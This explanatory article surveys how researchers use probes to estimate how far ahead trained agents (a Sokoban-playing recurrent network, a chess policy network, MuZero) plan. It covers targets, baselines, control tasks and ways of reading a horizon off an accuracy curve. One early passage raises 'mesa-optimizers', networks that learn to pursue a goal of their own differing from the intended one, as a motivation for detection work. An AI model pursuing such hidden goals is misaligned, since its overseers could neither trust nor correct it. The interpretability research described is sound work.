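# Measuring an agent's planning horizon from how far ahead probes can decode its future steps

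## What a planning horizon is and how a probe could measure it

An agent's planning horizon is how far it looks into the future when it decides what to do. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses this definition to classify agents. Some ignore the future, some look a fixed number of steps ahead, and some look ahead a finite number of steps that isn't set in advance, such as however many it takes to reach a destination. If a programmer wrote the look-ahead into an agent, the horizon can be read from the code. If the agent is a neural network that learned to act by trial and error, researchers look for the horizon in its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. They record these activations and the agent's actions as it plays, then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict later events from earlier activations. They measure how the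 probe's accuracy changes as the gap between the two widens. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict an agent's moves in this box-pushing puzzle about 50 steps ahead. This would suggest a planning horizon of about 50 steps in a network that nobody programmed to plan, but how well the result supports that conclusion depends on the probe, the puzzle, how long the network has had to compute, and what one means by a horizon.

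Researchers want to measure the planning horizon mainly because it helps show whether a network plans or reacts. A chess network might pick a strong move by working out what follows from it, or it might have learned to recognise a good knight fork and play it whenever the pattern appears. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues pose the question in roughly those terms in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). If a small probe can decode from the activations a move that the network will make several turns later, and an equally small probe cannot decode it from the board alone, it is harder to believe that the network only reacts. Researchers also connect the question to safety. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training could produce "mesa-optimizers", networks that have learned to pursue a goal of their own, which might differ from the one the training was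 meant to instil. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the Sokoban work, presents that work in *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) as a first step towards detecting such networks automatically and finding out what their goals are. Measuring the horizon would contribute modestly to that, since it gives the length of a plan but not its purpose.

### Four quantities with one name

The discount horizon comes from training. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a reward *i* steps away is usually multiplied by γ^*i*, where γ is the discount factor. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent with γ = 0.97. The weights 1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33, so the whole discounted future has as much weight as about 33 undiscounted steps. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, uses this formula to make the strong claim that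 an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead.

A 50-step plan is compatible with a 33-step discount horizon. The 33-step figure depends on a convention for defining the horizon. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses ln(½)/ln γ, the point by which half of the total weight has accumulated, which is 23 steps at γ = 0.97. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a horizon long enough to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight, which is 99 steps for ε = 5%. The discount also shrinks distant rewards without cutting them off. In Sokoban, finishing a level earns the agent 10 points and putting one box on its target earns 1. From 50 steps away, the finishing bonus is still worth 10 × 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 2.2, more than twice the value of a box put in place now. The discount horizon also describes the training objective rather than what the network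 computes.

For agents that explicitly try out future moves in a tree, search depth is the number of moves from the present position to the furthest one the search considers. A programmer can set it or log it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) set it for the agent MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At the maximum depth, the search stops and uses the network's value estimate, which predicts all the reward still to come. Two-step planning worked surprisingly well, even in Go. A shallow search therefore does not make an agent short-sighted, because the value estimate at the end of each line of moves accounts for later reward.

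The decodable horizon is the largest gap at which a probe still meets some stated criterion. The 50-step figure is a decodable horizon. The causal horizon is the largest gap at which changing the decoded future also changes what the agent does. The two can differ because a network may carry information that it never uses, a caveat Cruz (2025) raises about his own probes in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Causal evidence is also harder to get. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. The agents rediscovered more of the published probing results than of the published intervention results.

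A single agent can have very different values for these quantities. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of MuZero that plays Atari video games. Its discount factor is 0.997, which gives a discount horizon of about 333 steps. Before each decision it runs 50 simulations. Each adds one position to the search tree, so no line can be more than 50 moves deep, and most will be far shorter. Its internal model of the game was trained on stretches of only five steps. The Sokoban agent has a discount horizon of 33, a decodable horizon near 50, and no search depth in the programmer's sense.

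### Sokoban

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The goal is to get every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the consequences. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle.

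The Sokoban experiments mostly use Boxoban, a public set of computer-generated levels with four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid. Walls fill the outer edge and leave 8 × 8 squares for play. Besides giving rewards for boxes and for finishing, Taufeeque and colleagues subtract 0.1 points per step to discourage delay, and in evaluation they stop an episode after 120 steps. The median solution in the easiest training set takes 30 steps. The game suits the measurement well because irreversible pushes favour an agent that decides its later moves before it makes the early ones, and because the board is small enough for a researcher to probe every square.

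### The agents

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main agent in this work, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It is a recurrent network, so it carries memory from one step to the next. The memory is arranged as a grid, with separate memory cells for each square of the board. DRC(D,N) stacks D recurrent layers and runs the stack N times before every action; each run is called a tick. DRC(3,3) therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence before each move, and it has about 1.29 million parameters.

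The agent is "model-free", meaning that it learns from reward alone and has no component that simulates the game. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They checked whether the agent coped with new levels, learned from little data, and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. It did all three, and solved 99% of the easiest test levels. Complex learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They also define planning more strictly, requiring an agent to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

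Two other networks serve as comparisons. DRC(1,1) has the same design but only one layer and one tick, so it has a memory but does much less computation per move. The ResNet is a feed-forward network with no memory between steps, so it has to work everything out again from each board. It has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3), but in the training runs of Taufeeque and colleagues it solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3).

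Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues, and Cruz, study only the policy network, without the search. This network takes a single position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass through its layers, so any looking ahead it does must happen within that pass. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a word. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

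MuZero is an example of an agent that searches with an explicit model. It turns its recent observations into an internal state. A learned dynamics function then takes a state and a candidate move and returns the next state and the expected reward, while a prediction function identifies promising moves from any state and estimates its value. The tree search uses these functions to explore lines of play, and the agent favours the moves that the search visited most. Hamrick and colleagues got it to solve 97% of their Sokoban levels with 25 simulations per move. Researchers can log how deep such a search went and check a probe's answer against that depth.

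### Probes

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It takes the activations as a list of numbers *g*, computes a learned weighted sum *w_c* · *g* for each possible answer *c*, and picks the answer with the highest sum. One probe from Bush and colleagues takes the 32 memory values that a single DRC layer holds for a single square and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off that square (up, down, left, right, or never). It has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of the five answers. Its training labels come from finished episodes, which show where the boxes went.

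The probe is deliberately small. A large enough classifier could work out a Sokoban solution from any faithful description of the board, so its success would reveal nothing about the agent. A probe with 160 parameters could hardly do this, so a good score suggests that the agent's network had already done most of the computation.

### Scores

Accuracy, the share of answers that the probe gets right, is a misleading score here because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. Suppose a board has 100 squares and the agent will push a box off 10 of them. A probe that answers "never" for every square is useless, but its accuracy is 90%. A useful probe might predict pushes off 12 squares and be right about 8 of them. With 4 false alarms and 2 missed pushes, its accuracy is 94%, only 4 percentage points higher.

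Precision is the share of the marked squares that are correct, here 8/12. Recall is the share of the real pushes that the probe finds, here 8/10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 8/(2 × 8 + 4 + 2), or 0.73. Macro F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

| Score | Probe that always answers "never" | Probe that marks 12 squares, 8 correctly |
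|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Recall for "push" | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 for "push" | 0 | 0.73 |
| F1 for "never" | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

If the four push directions count as separate answers, the worthless probe's macro F1 drops further, to 0.19. Bush and colleagues report macro F1 because so many squares are labeled "never". Taufeeque and colleagues also report an F1, but they pool the yes-or-no decisions for all the answers into one count, so the two papers' F1 figures are not comparable. If that pool includes the "never" answer, their F1 equals plain accuracy, because every wrong answer adds one false alarm and one miss.

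AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't require choosing a cutoff score for a "yes". If two push squares score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other squares score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC to measure how well individual memory channels of DRC(3,3) predict moves at various distances, without a trained probe.

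### From scores to a horizon

Measuring a planning horizon requires testing a probe at many distances. The lag, *k*, is the number of steps between the activations the probe reads and the event it predicts, and the plot of the probe's score against lag is the accuracy curve. Much of the earlier work had no such curve. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that in studies of future words, probe designers fixed *k* in advance, at four tokens (words or pieces of words) in one well-known case. Success at four tokens shows that the horizon is at least four tokens, but not how much longer it might be.

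The curve also needs a floor, which is the score at each lag of a comparison with no access to the trained network's computation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's activations on ordinary text to predict the token *k* places ahead. Their accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew, and at *k* = 8 it matched that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Some of the probes' predictions at that distance are still correct, but the model's activations add nothing to their accuracy.

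Conversely, a low score can still be well above chance. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the best probe decoded all five of an agent's next moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing among four moves. Other curves have no point that marks where the horizon ends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained a separate two-layer probe for each distance into the future and found nearly the same error at all of them, which does not favor a long horizon over a short one.

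## Choosing what to predict, the probe and the comparison

Two teams can probe the same agent and get very different planning horizons, depending on which future event the probe predicts, which activations it reads, how large it is, and what baseline they compare it with. The choice of event probably matters most. Bush and colleagues tried two kinds of target on one DRC(3,3) agent, and the agent would hardly seem to plan at all if judged by only one of them.

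### Predicting by time or by square

The most direct target is the action that the agent will take *n* steps from now. This target is time-indexed, meaning that the researcher fixes the time step and the probe predicts the action. Bush and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each *n* from 1 to 10 and for each of the agent's three layers. Each probe took the layer's entire memory as input, 32 values for each of 64 squares, and had 10,240 parameters. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the raw board. The probes trained on the agent's memory were more accurate, but not by much.

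A square-indexed target fixes the place and leaves the moment open. Bush and colleagues defined two of them:

- Agent Approach Direction is whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the episode and, if so, the direction from which it will do so the next time.
- Box Push Direction is whether the agent will push a box off a given square later in the episode and, if so, the direction in which the next such box will go.

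Both have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose a box must move three squares right to reach its target. Before the first push, Box Push Direction is "right" for the square under the box and for the next two squares. It is "never" for the target square, where the box will stay. After the first push, the value for the starting square changes to "never", unless another box will pass through later.

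To train the probes, Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, which gave them 106,600 time steps. They tested the probes on 25,700 time steps from 1,000 episodes on separate levels. They read the activations after the last of the three ticks in each step, and fitted every probe from five random starting points. The 160-parameter probe that reads one square is 64 times smaller than the time-indexed probes. A wider version reads a 3 × 3 patch and has 1,440 parameters. Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five answers gives these macro F1 scores:

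| Target | Probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction | one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Bush and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the plan. The agent's memory represents the routes that the agent and the boxes will take, but not when the agent will travel each part of them. A probe that reads the whole memory can get some information about the next ten actions from these routes, but it can't determine the actions directly because it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will follow.

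A linear probe also can't trace a route through a map of arrows. Finding the agent's fifth move on such a map means starting at the agent's square, following its arrow to the next square, and repeating this until the fifth move. A linear probe instead adds up fixed weights for all the squares at once, so an arrow in the top left corner counts the same whether the agent will get there in five steps or in fifty. Time-indexed probes could therefore do badly on an agent that had already settled its next fifty moves. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark during training, notes that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the information isn't linearly decodable where the researcher looked. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not plan by writing down a list of actions and then executing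 them in order. This seems right for a list in linear form, but their result doesn't put an upper limit on how far ahead the agent's routes extend.

Part of the contrast also comes from what each probe is compared with. The raw-board version of the time-indexed probe gets the whole board as input, while the raw-board version of the one-square probe gets only its own square and so has no information about where the nearest wall or target is. Its scores are consistent with a probe that predicts "right" for one kind of square, most likely a box that is not yet on a target, and "never" for nearly everything else. With a 3 × 3 patch, the raw-board score for Box Push Direction rises from 0.25 to 0.52. The gap between 0.52 and 0.94 is still wide, and it is a fairer measure of what the network adds than the gap between 0.25 and 0.87. The two experiments also use different scores, accuracy for the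 time-indexed probes and macro F1 for the square-indexed ones, so one can compare each probe with its own baseline but not with the other probe.

Later work supports the square-indexed reading. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights connecting certain memory channels encode how each action changes position. These weights extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. A network that plans this way has a natural place to store the direction in which a box leaves each square, but no obvious place to store which action it will take at a given step.

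The ten time-indexed Sokoban probes have a fixed look-ahead, though *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes the Sokoban probes in general that way. The targets for the square-indexed probes run to the end of the episode, so their training uses no lag. Researchers work out the lag afterwards by checking how long the agent took to make each predicted move.

Bush and colleagues also tried variants of their two targets. When the probe predicted only whether a box would leave the square, and not in which direction, scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the network encodes directions as well as places. Predicting the direction in which the agent leaves a square, instead of the direction in which it enters, moderately lowered the scores of one-square probes. The agent-direction probe of Taufeeque and colleagues also predicts the direction in which the agent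 leaves, so its target differs from that of Bush and colleagues' main agent probe, although the two probes sound identical.

Whether a probe works at all can depend on how far ahead its target extends. Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. Probing for Agent Approach Direction, the target that had worked in Sokoban, gave little evidence of a plan. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. Because the researchers chose that number, it would be a mistake to report it as the agent's planning horizon. They suspect that the agent plans as far as some attractive object, such as a power pill or an edible ghost, and that the 16-step target only correlates with what the agent represents.

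### What the researcher supplies and what the target omits

Taufeeque and colleagues build the square-indexed idea into their definition of a plan. A plan, in their terms, is a sequence of future actions. A network represents the plan if a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, satisfies

*a_k* ≈ *m*(*z_t*, *s_k*)

on average for *k* > *t*. Here *z_t* is the network's state now, *s_k* is the state of the game at a later step *k*, and *a_k* is the action that the agent takes at that step. In this formula *k* is a point in time, so the lag is *k* − *t*. The full definition adds a causal condition, that changing *z_t* also changes the plan.

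The future state *s_k* is an input to the model, so the probe doesn't have to work out where a box will be 50 steps from now, which may be the hardest part of looking that far ahead. It only has to predict the direction in which the box will leave the given location. An agent that follows a fixed direction at each location would satisfy the formula even if it had never planned a route. In a corridor one square wide, the walls alone rule out most of the answers.

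The "never" label restores some of the difficulty. To use it correctly, a probe has to distinguish the squares on the agent's route from the many squares that no box will leave, so it can't just predict a plausible direction for every square. But if researchers draw the accuracy curve only from pushes that later happened, the curve shows how many real pushes the probe found and not how many false ones it predicted. A probe that predicted a direction for every square could then do well.

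The target also omits some of the future, because it covers only the next event on each square. Suppose the agent will push one box right off a square at step 10 and another box down off the same square at step 40. The correct label is "right" until step 10 and "down" after that, so the target can test for the second push at most about 30 steps ahead. It can't test whether the network already represented that push at step 0. The target omits the most events in narrow passages that several boxes have to use. If a researcher scores the probe's output from before step 10 against the second push, even a network with a perfect plan will get a bad score.

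Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that box directions also leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will walk to reach the next one. They trained probes for some other parts of the plan. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions, compared with 74.2% for the next box the agent will move, 72.3% for the agent's own directions, and 54.3% for the next target it will fill. The 50-step figure is therefore for the part of the plan that is easiest to decode. The estimated horizon would probably be shorter if it required decoding the box directions, the order and the walking path together.

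Lag also needs a unit. Taufeeque and colleagues count environment steps, which include the walking between pushes. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and includes 15 pushes, and a probe can decode the last push from the start. The decodable horizon is then 50 steps or 15 pushes. On another level where the boxes are closer together, the same 15 pushes might take 25 steps, and the horizon in steps would halve even though the plan for the boxes was just as long. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, and a four-step loop adds four steps to the lag of every later push without adding anything to the plan. Steps are the right unit for a comparison with the discount horizon, which is also measured in steps, but pushes are closer to the number of decisions the agent has to get right.

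### The probe's input and size

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan locally, with the information about each square at the matching position in memory. Their evidence is that widening the probe from one square to nine raises the score of the raw-board probe much more than that of the probe on the agent's memory. They found the same pattern with 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches.

The gain on the agent's memory is small by comparison. At layer 1, the wider probe raises the score for Box Push Direction from 0.87 to 0.94, which roughly halves the shortfall from a perfect score. The probe's width also changes how the layers rank. Layer 2 looks clearly better than the others for box pushes with one-square probes, but all three layers are within about 0.01 of each other with 3 × 3 probes. One possible reason is that some information is stored slightly out of place. Taufeeque and colleagues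 found a memory channel that marks the target squares with an offset of one square, so a one-square probe would read the wrong position for that information.

Square-by-square probes also depend on the network's memory being laid out like the board. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a shorter account of the experiments by Bush and colleagues, suggests that the DRC's grid-shaped memory made it more likely to learn an implicit model of the game in that form. Bush and colleagues don't expect this of every agent, and they say researchers would have to probe all of a layer's activations together if the agent had no such layout, as with a simple fully connected network that controls a simulated robot. The probe then needs many more parameters, which makes it harder to rule out that the probe has learned the task itself.

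A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses. The language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* encodes a rough map of its grid world nonlinearly, so researchers who used only linear probes might have concluded that it had no map. But more capacity does not always mean a higher score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer on small sequence models. The nonlinear probe scored 0.969 to the linear probe's 0.961 in one case, but 0.525 to 0.560 in another. If both types of probe give about the same horizon, it is harder to attribute the result to the probe's capacity.

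The choice of training and test data can matter as much as the probe's size. Bush and colleagues test on levels that were not in the probe's training data. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their validation set as 20% of the time steps from the hard levels. If steps from one episode are in both the training and validation sets, the probe is tested on nearly the same boards and labels it was trained on, and its score will be too high. Their probes are small, so this probably doesn't explain much of the result, but splitting by level would remove the doubt. Taufeeque and colleagues also leave out the first five steps of every episode because the plan is still forming then, so their F1 score applies to an agent that has already had some time to compute.

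### Which layers to read

The ResNet is the clearest case of an estimate that depends on which layers the probe reads. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate box-direction probe on each layer, and the best reached an F1 score of 63.9%. A probe that read all the layers together reached 84.5%, close to the score for DRC(3,3). Someone who had tried only single layers would have concluded that the ResNet has a much poorer plan than the DRC.

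Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, so no single layer holds all of it. That is plausible, but the combined probe also reads far more values, 1,024 per square, and may be joining pieces of a plan that the network itself never joins. Testing a combined probe of the same size on an untrained ResNet would help distinguish the two explanations. The DRC scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. The probe that scores 86.4% for box directions reads 192 values per square, 64 from each of the three layers, while the one-square probes of Bush and colleagues read 32.

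In deep networks, the best layer to probe depends on the target. Bush and colleagues trained a different ResNet, with 24 blocks. One-square probes of its layers improved until about layer 10 for box pushes and then got worse, while those for the agent's movements improved until about layer 16. They take this to mean that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then the agent movements this requires. They also trained DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick per step. It clearly represented box pushes only at layers 6 to 8 and the agent's movements only at layers 8 and 9, so a probe on its first five layers would have found no robust sign of either.

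The measured horizon also depends on when the activations are read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that activations from before the model's written reasoning preserved longer plans, while activations from after it were more sharply focused on the next action. Reading only the later activations would therefore make the agent's planning horizon look shorter. The DRC differs in that its plan gets better as it computes.

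### One probe or one for each lag

A square-indexed probe uses the same classifier weights at every lag, whether a box will leave its square on the next step or 50 steps later. If it succeeds at both, the network must represent near and distant pushes in a similar way, as one would expect of a single connected plan. The disadvantage is that short lags dominate the training data. A push at step 20 provides examples at lags of 1 to 20, so every push contributes short lags but only late pushes contribute long ones. If the network represented distant pushes in a different form, the probe might miss them.

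Separate probes, like those in *Where's the Plan?*, avoid this problem because each one can learn whatever form the information takes at its own lag. But they have less training data at the long lags that determine the horizon. An episode of 30 steps contains 25 pairs of moments that are 5 steps apart and none that are 50 steps apart. A score that falls with lag may therefore reflect only the shortage of data. Researchers can check this by giving every probe the same number of examples, or by training a probe at one lag and testing it at another.

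*Internal Planning in Language Models* argues against using probe losses to measure how much information a network carries about future text, because these losses also depend on how complex and variable the target is, which can change with distance. The paper instead compresses the network's activations into a small set of codes and measures the mutual information between the codes for the text so far and the codes for the text to come, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This method doesn't require training a probe for each distance. However, the size of the code set limits the values, and the paper scales them by the largest value in the same experiment. The scaled values can show that one task leads to longer-range planning than another, but not how many steps ahead the network plans.

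### What the probe has to beat

The raw-board probe shows how well a probe of the same design can predict the agent's future steps from the picture of the level. In Sokoban, the activations can't contain information about the future that the boards lack. The player sees the whole board, the game has no randomness, and after training, Bush and colleagues' agent always takes its top-rated action. The boards so far therefore determine everything the agent will do, and a large enough classifier could in principle predict every move from them. This means the comparison only makes sense between probes of limited size.

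This makes it hard to say how strong the floor should be. *Excess Separability* recommends a control with two parts, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the data. This works well for detecting contaminated benchmarks, where surface clues are the main worry. Applied literally to Sokoban, it would set a floor that no agent could beat. A very weak floor is too easy to beat, as the one-square raw-board probe shows. The raw-board probe also receives only the present board, while the DRC retains information from earlier ones. An agent that has just pushed a box right three times will often push it right again, so a probe of the DRC could use this memory to predict the next push even if the agent had no plan. Giving the comparison probe the last few boards as well would test whether memory explains the DRC probe's advantage.

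An untrained network with the same architecture addresses several of these mismatches. Researchers show it the same episodes, read its activations, and train probes to predict the trained agent's later moves. Its random layers still mix information from neighbouring squares and earlier boards into each position, so a one-square probe has access to information about much more of the level than a single raw square contains. If the probe does better on the trained network, the advantage comes from training, but it could reflect useful features of the board that don't amount to a plan. The chess experiments use this kind of baseline.

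For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues provide something close to an untrained-network floor. They saved the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million of its training and fitted new probes to each saved version. The probes' scores improved mostly early on, and at 50 million transitions they were still somewhat below those for the finished agent. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the scores. The comparison is not exact, because the labels for each version come from its own behaviour, and a bad player's behaviour may be easier or harder to predict than a good player's.

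### Control tasks

A control task measures how much the probe can learn without help from the network's representation of the target. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in 2019 for probes of grammar in language models. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe to get the real probe's selectivity. If the real probe scores 90% and the control probe 85%, the selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the network represents the target.

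The random labels need some structure, or the control probe will have nothing to learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same throughout the text. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words, so its score shows how much memorising could contribute to the real result.

*Refit the Probe* uses a control that would suit games well. It pairs the activations from one sequence with the whole series of labels from another. In Sokoban, researchers could pair the activations from one episode with the box pushes from another. This preserves how often each direction occurs and how pushes run out towards the end, but it breaks the link between the network's activations and its own future. The paper's control probes stayed at the level reachable by knowing only the position in the sequence. On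 a task with two equally likely answers, they scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

Controls matter most when there are few possible answers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained nonlinear probes on six language models to predict an object's colour, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which colours occur. On one model, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control probe scored 0.882. The control matched or beat the real probe on all six models. Sokoban probes choose among five answers, one of which is correct for most of the board, so they could also score well just by learning which answers are common.

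Selectivity can mislead because it depends on how hard the control task is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties because the control labels depended only on the word's identity, which was easier to decode than the grammar. For another group of tasks, the control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score. A study should therefore report the real and control probes' scores, not just the difference between them.

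No single control answers every objection, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three together. Shuffled labels test whether the probe can succeed without a real link between activations and labels. A random compression to 64 features shows how well the probe still predicts the labels with a smaller input. A classifier given only the text of each scenario shows how well the labels can be predicted without the model, and the raw-board probe serves the same purpose in Sokoban.

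### Why every lag needs its own floor

An average floor is not enough, because the difficulty of prediction changes with the lag. *W2A* (2026) shows this with a model that controls a robot. The researchers trained linear probes to predict where the robot's gripper and the objects around it would appear in the camera image at the current step and 5 and 10 steps later. They compared the full model with a version trained without the part meant to teach it how scenes develop.

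| Prediction | Error, full model (pixels) | Error, comparison model (pixels) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 steps ahead | 8.2 | 13.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 steps ahead | 13.1 | 23.8 | 10.7 |

The full model's advantage over the comparison model is largest at the longest lag. The full model's error more than doubles over ten steps, but the comparison model's error grows much faster. A horizon based on the full model's error alone would be too short, because the rising error would be mistaken for lost knowledge of the future.

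The mistake can also go the other way. Only long episodes contribute to long lags, and long episodes are not typical. Taufeeque and colleagues report that once a level has become unsolvable, their agent walks in circles until time runs out. Its action 40 steps later may be easy to predict from the loop, so a time-indexed probe could score better at a lag of 40 than at 20. Detecting this would require a floor that includes the same episodes at the same lag.

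*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example of how to build such a floor. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers patch it into the model. Early states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

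The same method would work for planning horizons, with lag in place of position. For each lag, researchers would shuffle the future moves among the examples at that lag, retrain the probe, and plot its score beneath the real curve. This would remove any advantage the probe gets from some moves being more common at that lag, but not what it can infer from the walls and boxes. The study would therefore still need a probe trained on the raw board or on an untrained network's activations at each lag.

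### What a study should report

A reader can interpret a decodable horizon only if the study gives:

- the exact target, including how far into the future it extends, and any other targets that the researchers tried
- what the probe receives about the future, such as the square where the event will happen, and how the study treats repeated visits to a square
- the unit of lag, and the number of examples and episodes at each lag
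- the layers, squares and moment from which the activations come, and the number of parameters in the probe
- the levels and time steps used for training and testing, and whether the split is by level or by time step
- whether one probe covers all lags or each lag has its own
- the score of each comparison at every lag, with its input and size.

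## Turning an accuracy curve into a horizon

Once researchers have a probe's score at every lag, they need a rule for deciding where the horizon ends. Several are reasonable, and on the same data one can give a horizon ten times as long as another.

Let *A*(*k*) be the probe's score at lag *k*. Let *B*(*k*) be the floor, the comparison probe's score at the same lag. The corrected score is

*S*(*k*) = (*A*(*k*) − *B*(*k*)) / (1 − *B*(*k*)).

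The denominator is the comparison probe's error rate, and the numerator is how much lower the real probe's error rate is. *S* is therefore the share of the comparison probe's errors that probing the network's activations removes. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better than the comparison, and negative for one that does worse. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form, with the agreement expected by chance in place of *B*.

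There are three ways to read a horizon off these curves:

- **A fixed threshold on *A*.** The horizon is the largest lag at which the probe's own score is at least, say, 0.90. This is how far ahead an observer could predict the agent with that reliability, wherever the information comes from.
- **A threshold on *S*.** The horizon is the largest lag at which the activations still remove a given share of the comparison's errors.
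- **The last detectable advantage.** The horizon is the last lag at which *A* exceeds *B* by more than sampling error could explain, however small the advantage is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Lag *k* | Probe *A* | Floor *B* | Corrected *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
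| 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At lag 50, for example, *S* = (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50. Four thresholds give these horizons:

| Criterion | Horizon |
|---|---|
| *A* at least 0.90 | 50 |
| *A* at least 0.95 | 5 |
| *S* at least 0.80 | 10 |
| *S* at least 0.50 | 50 |

Between lags 1 and 50, the probe's score falls by only 9 points while the corrected score falls by almost half, because the distant moves in this example are easier to predict from the board. A reader who saw only column *A* would think the network encoded nearly as much about step 50 as about the next step.

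Small changes in the probes' scores would shorten both of the 50-step horizons. If the probe scored 0.89 at lag 50, both would drop to 20. A slightly better comparison probe, scoring 0.81, would lower *S* to 0.47 and also reduce the horizon for *S* ≥ 0.50 to 20. The spacing of the lags in the table also limits the precision of the horizons. *A* crosses 0.95 between lags 5 and 10, so "5" means at least 5 and less than 10. "50" means at least 50, because the table stops there.

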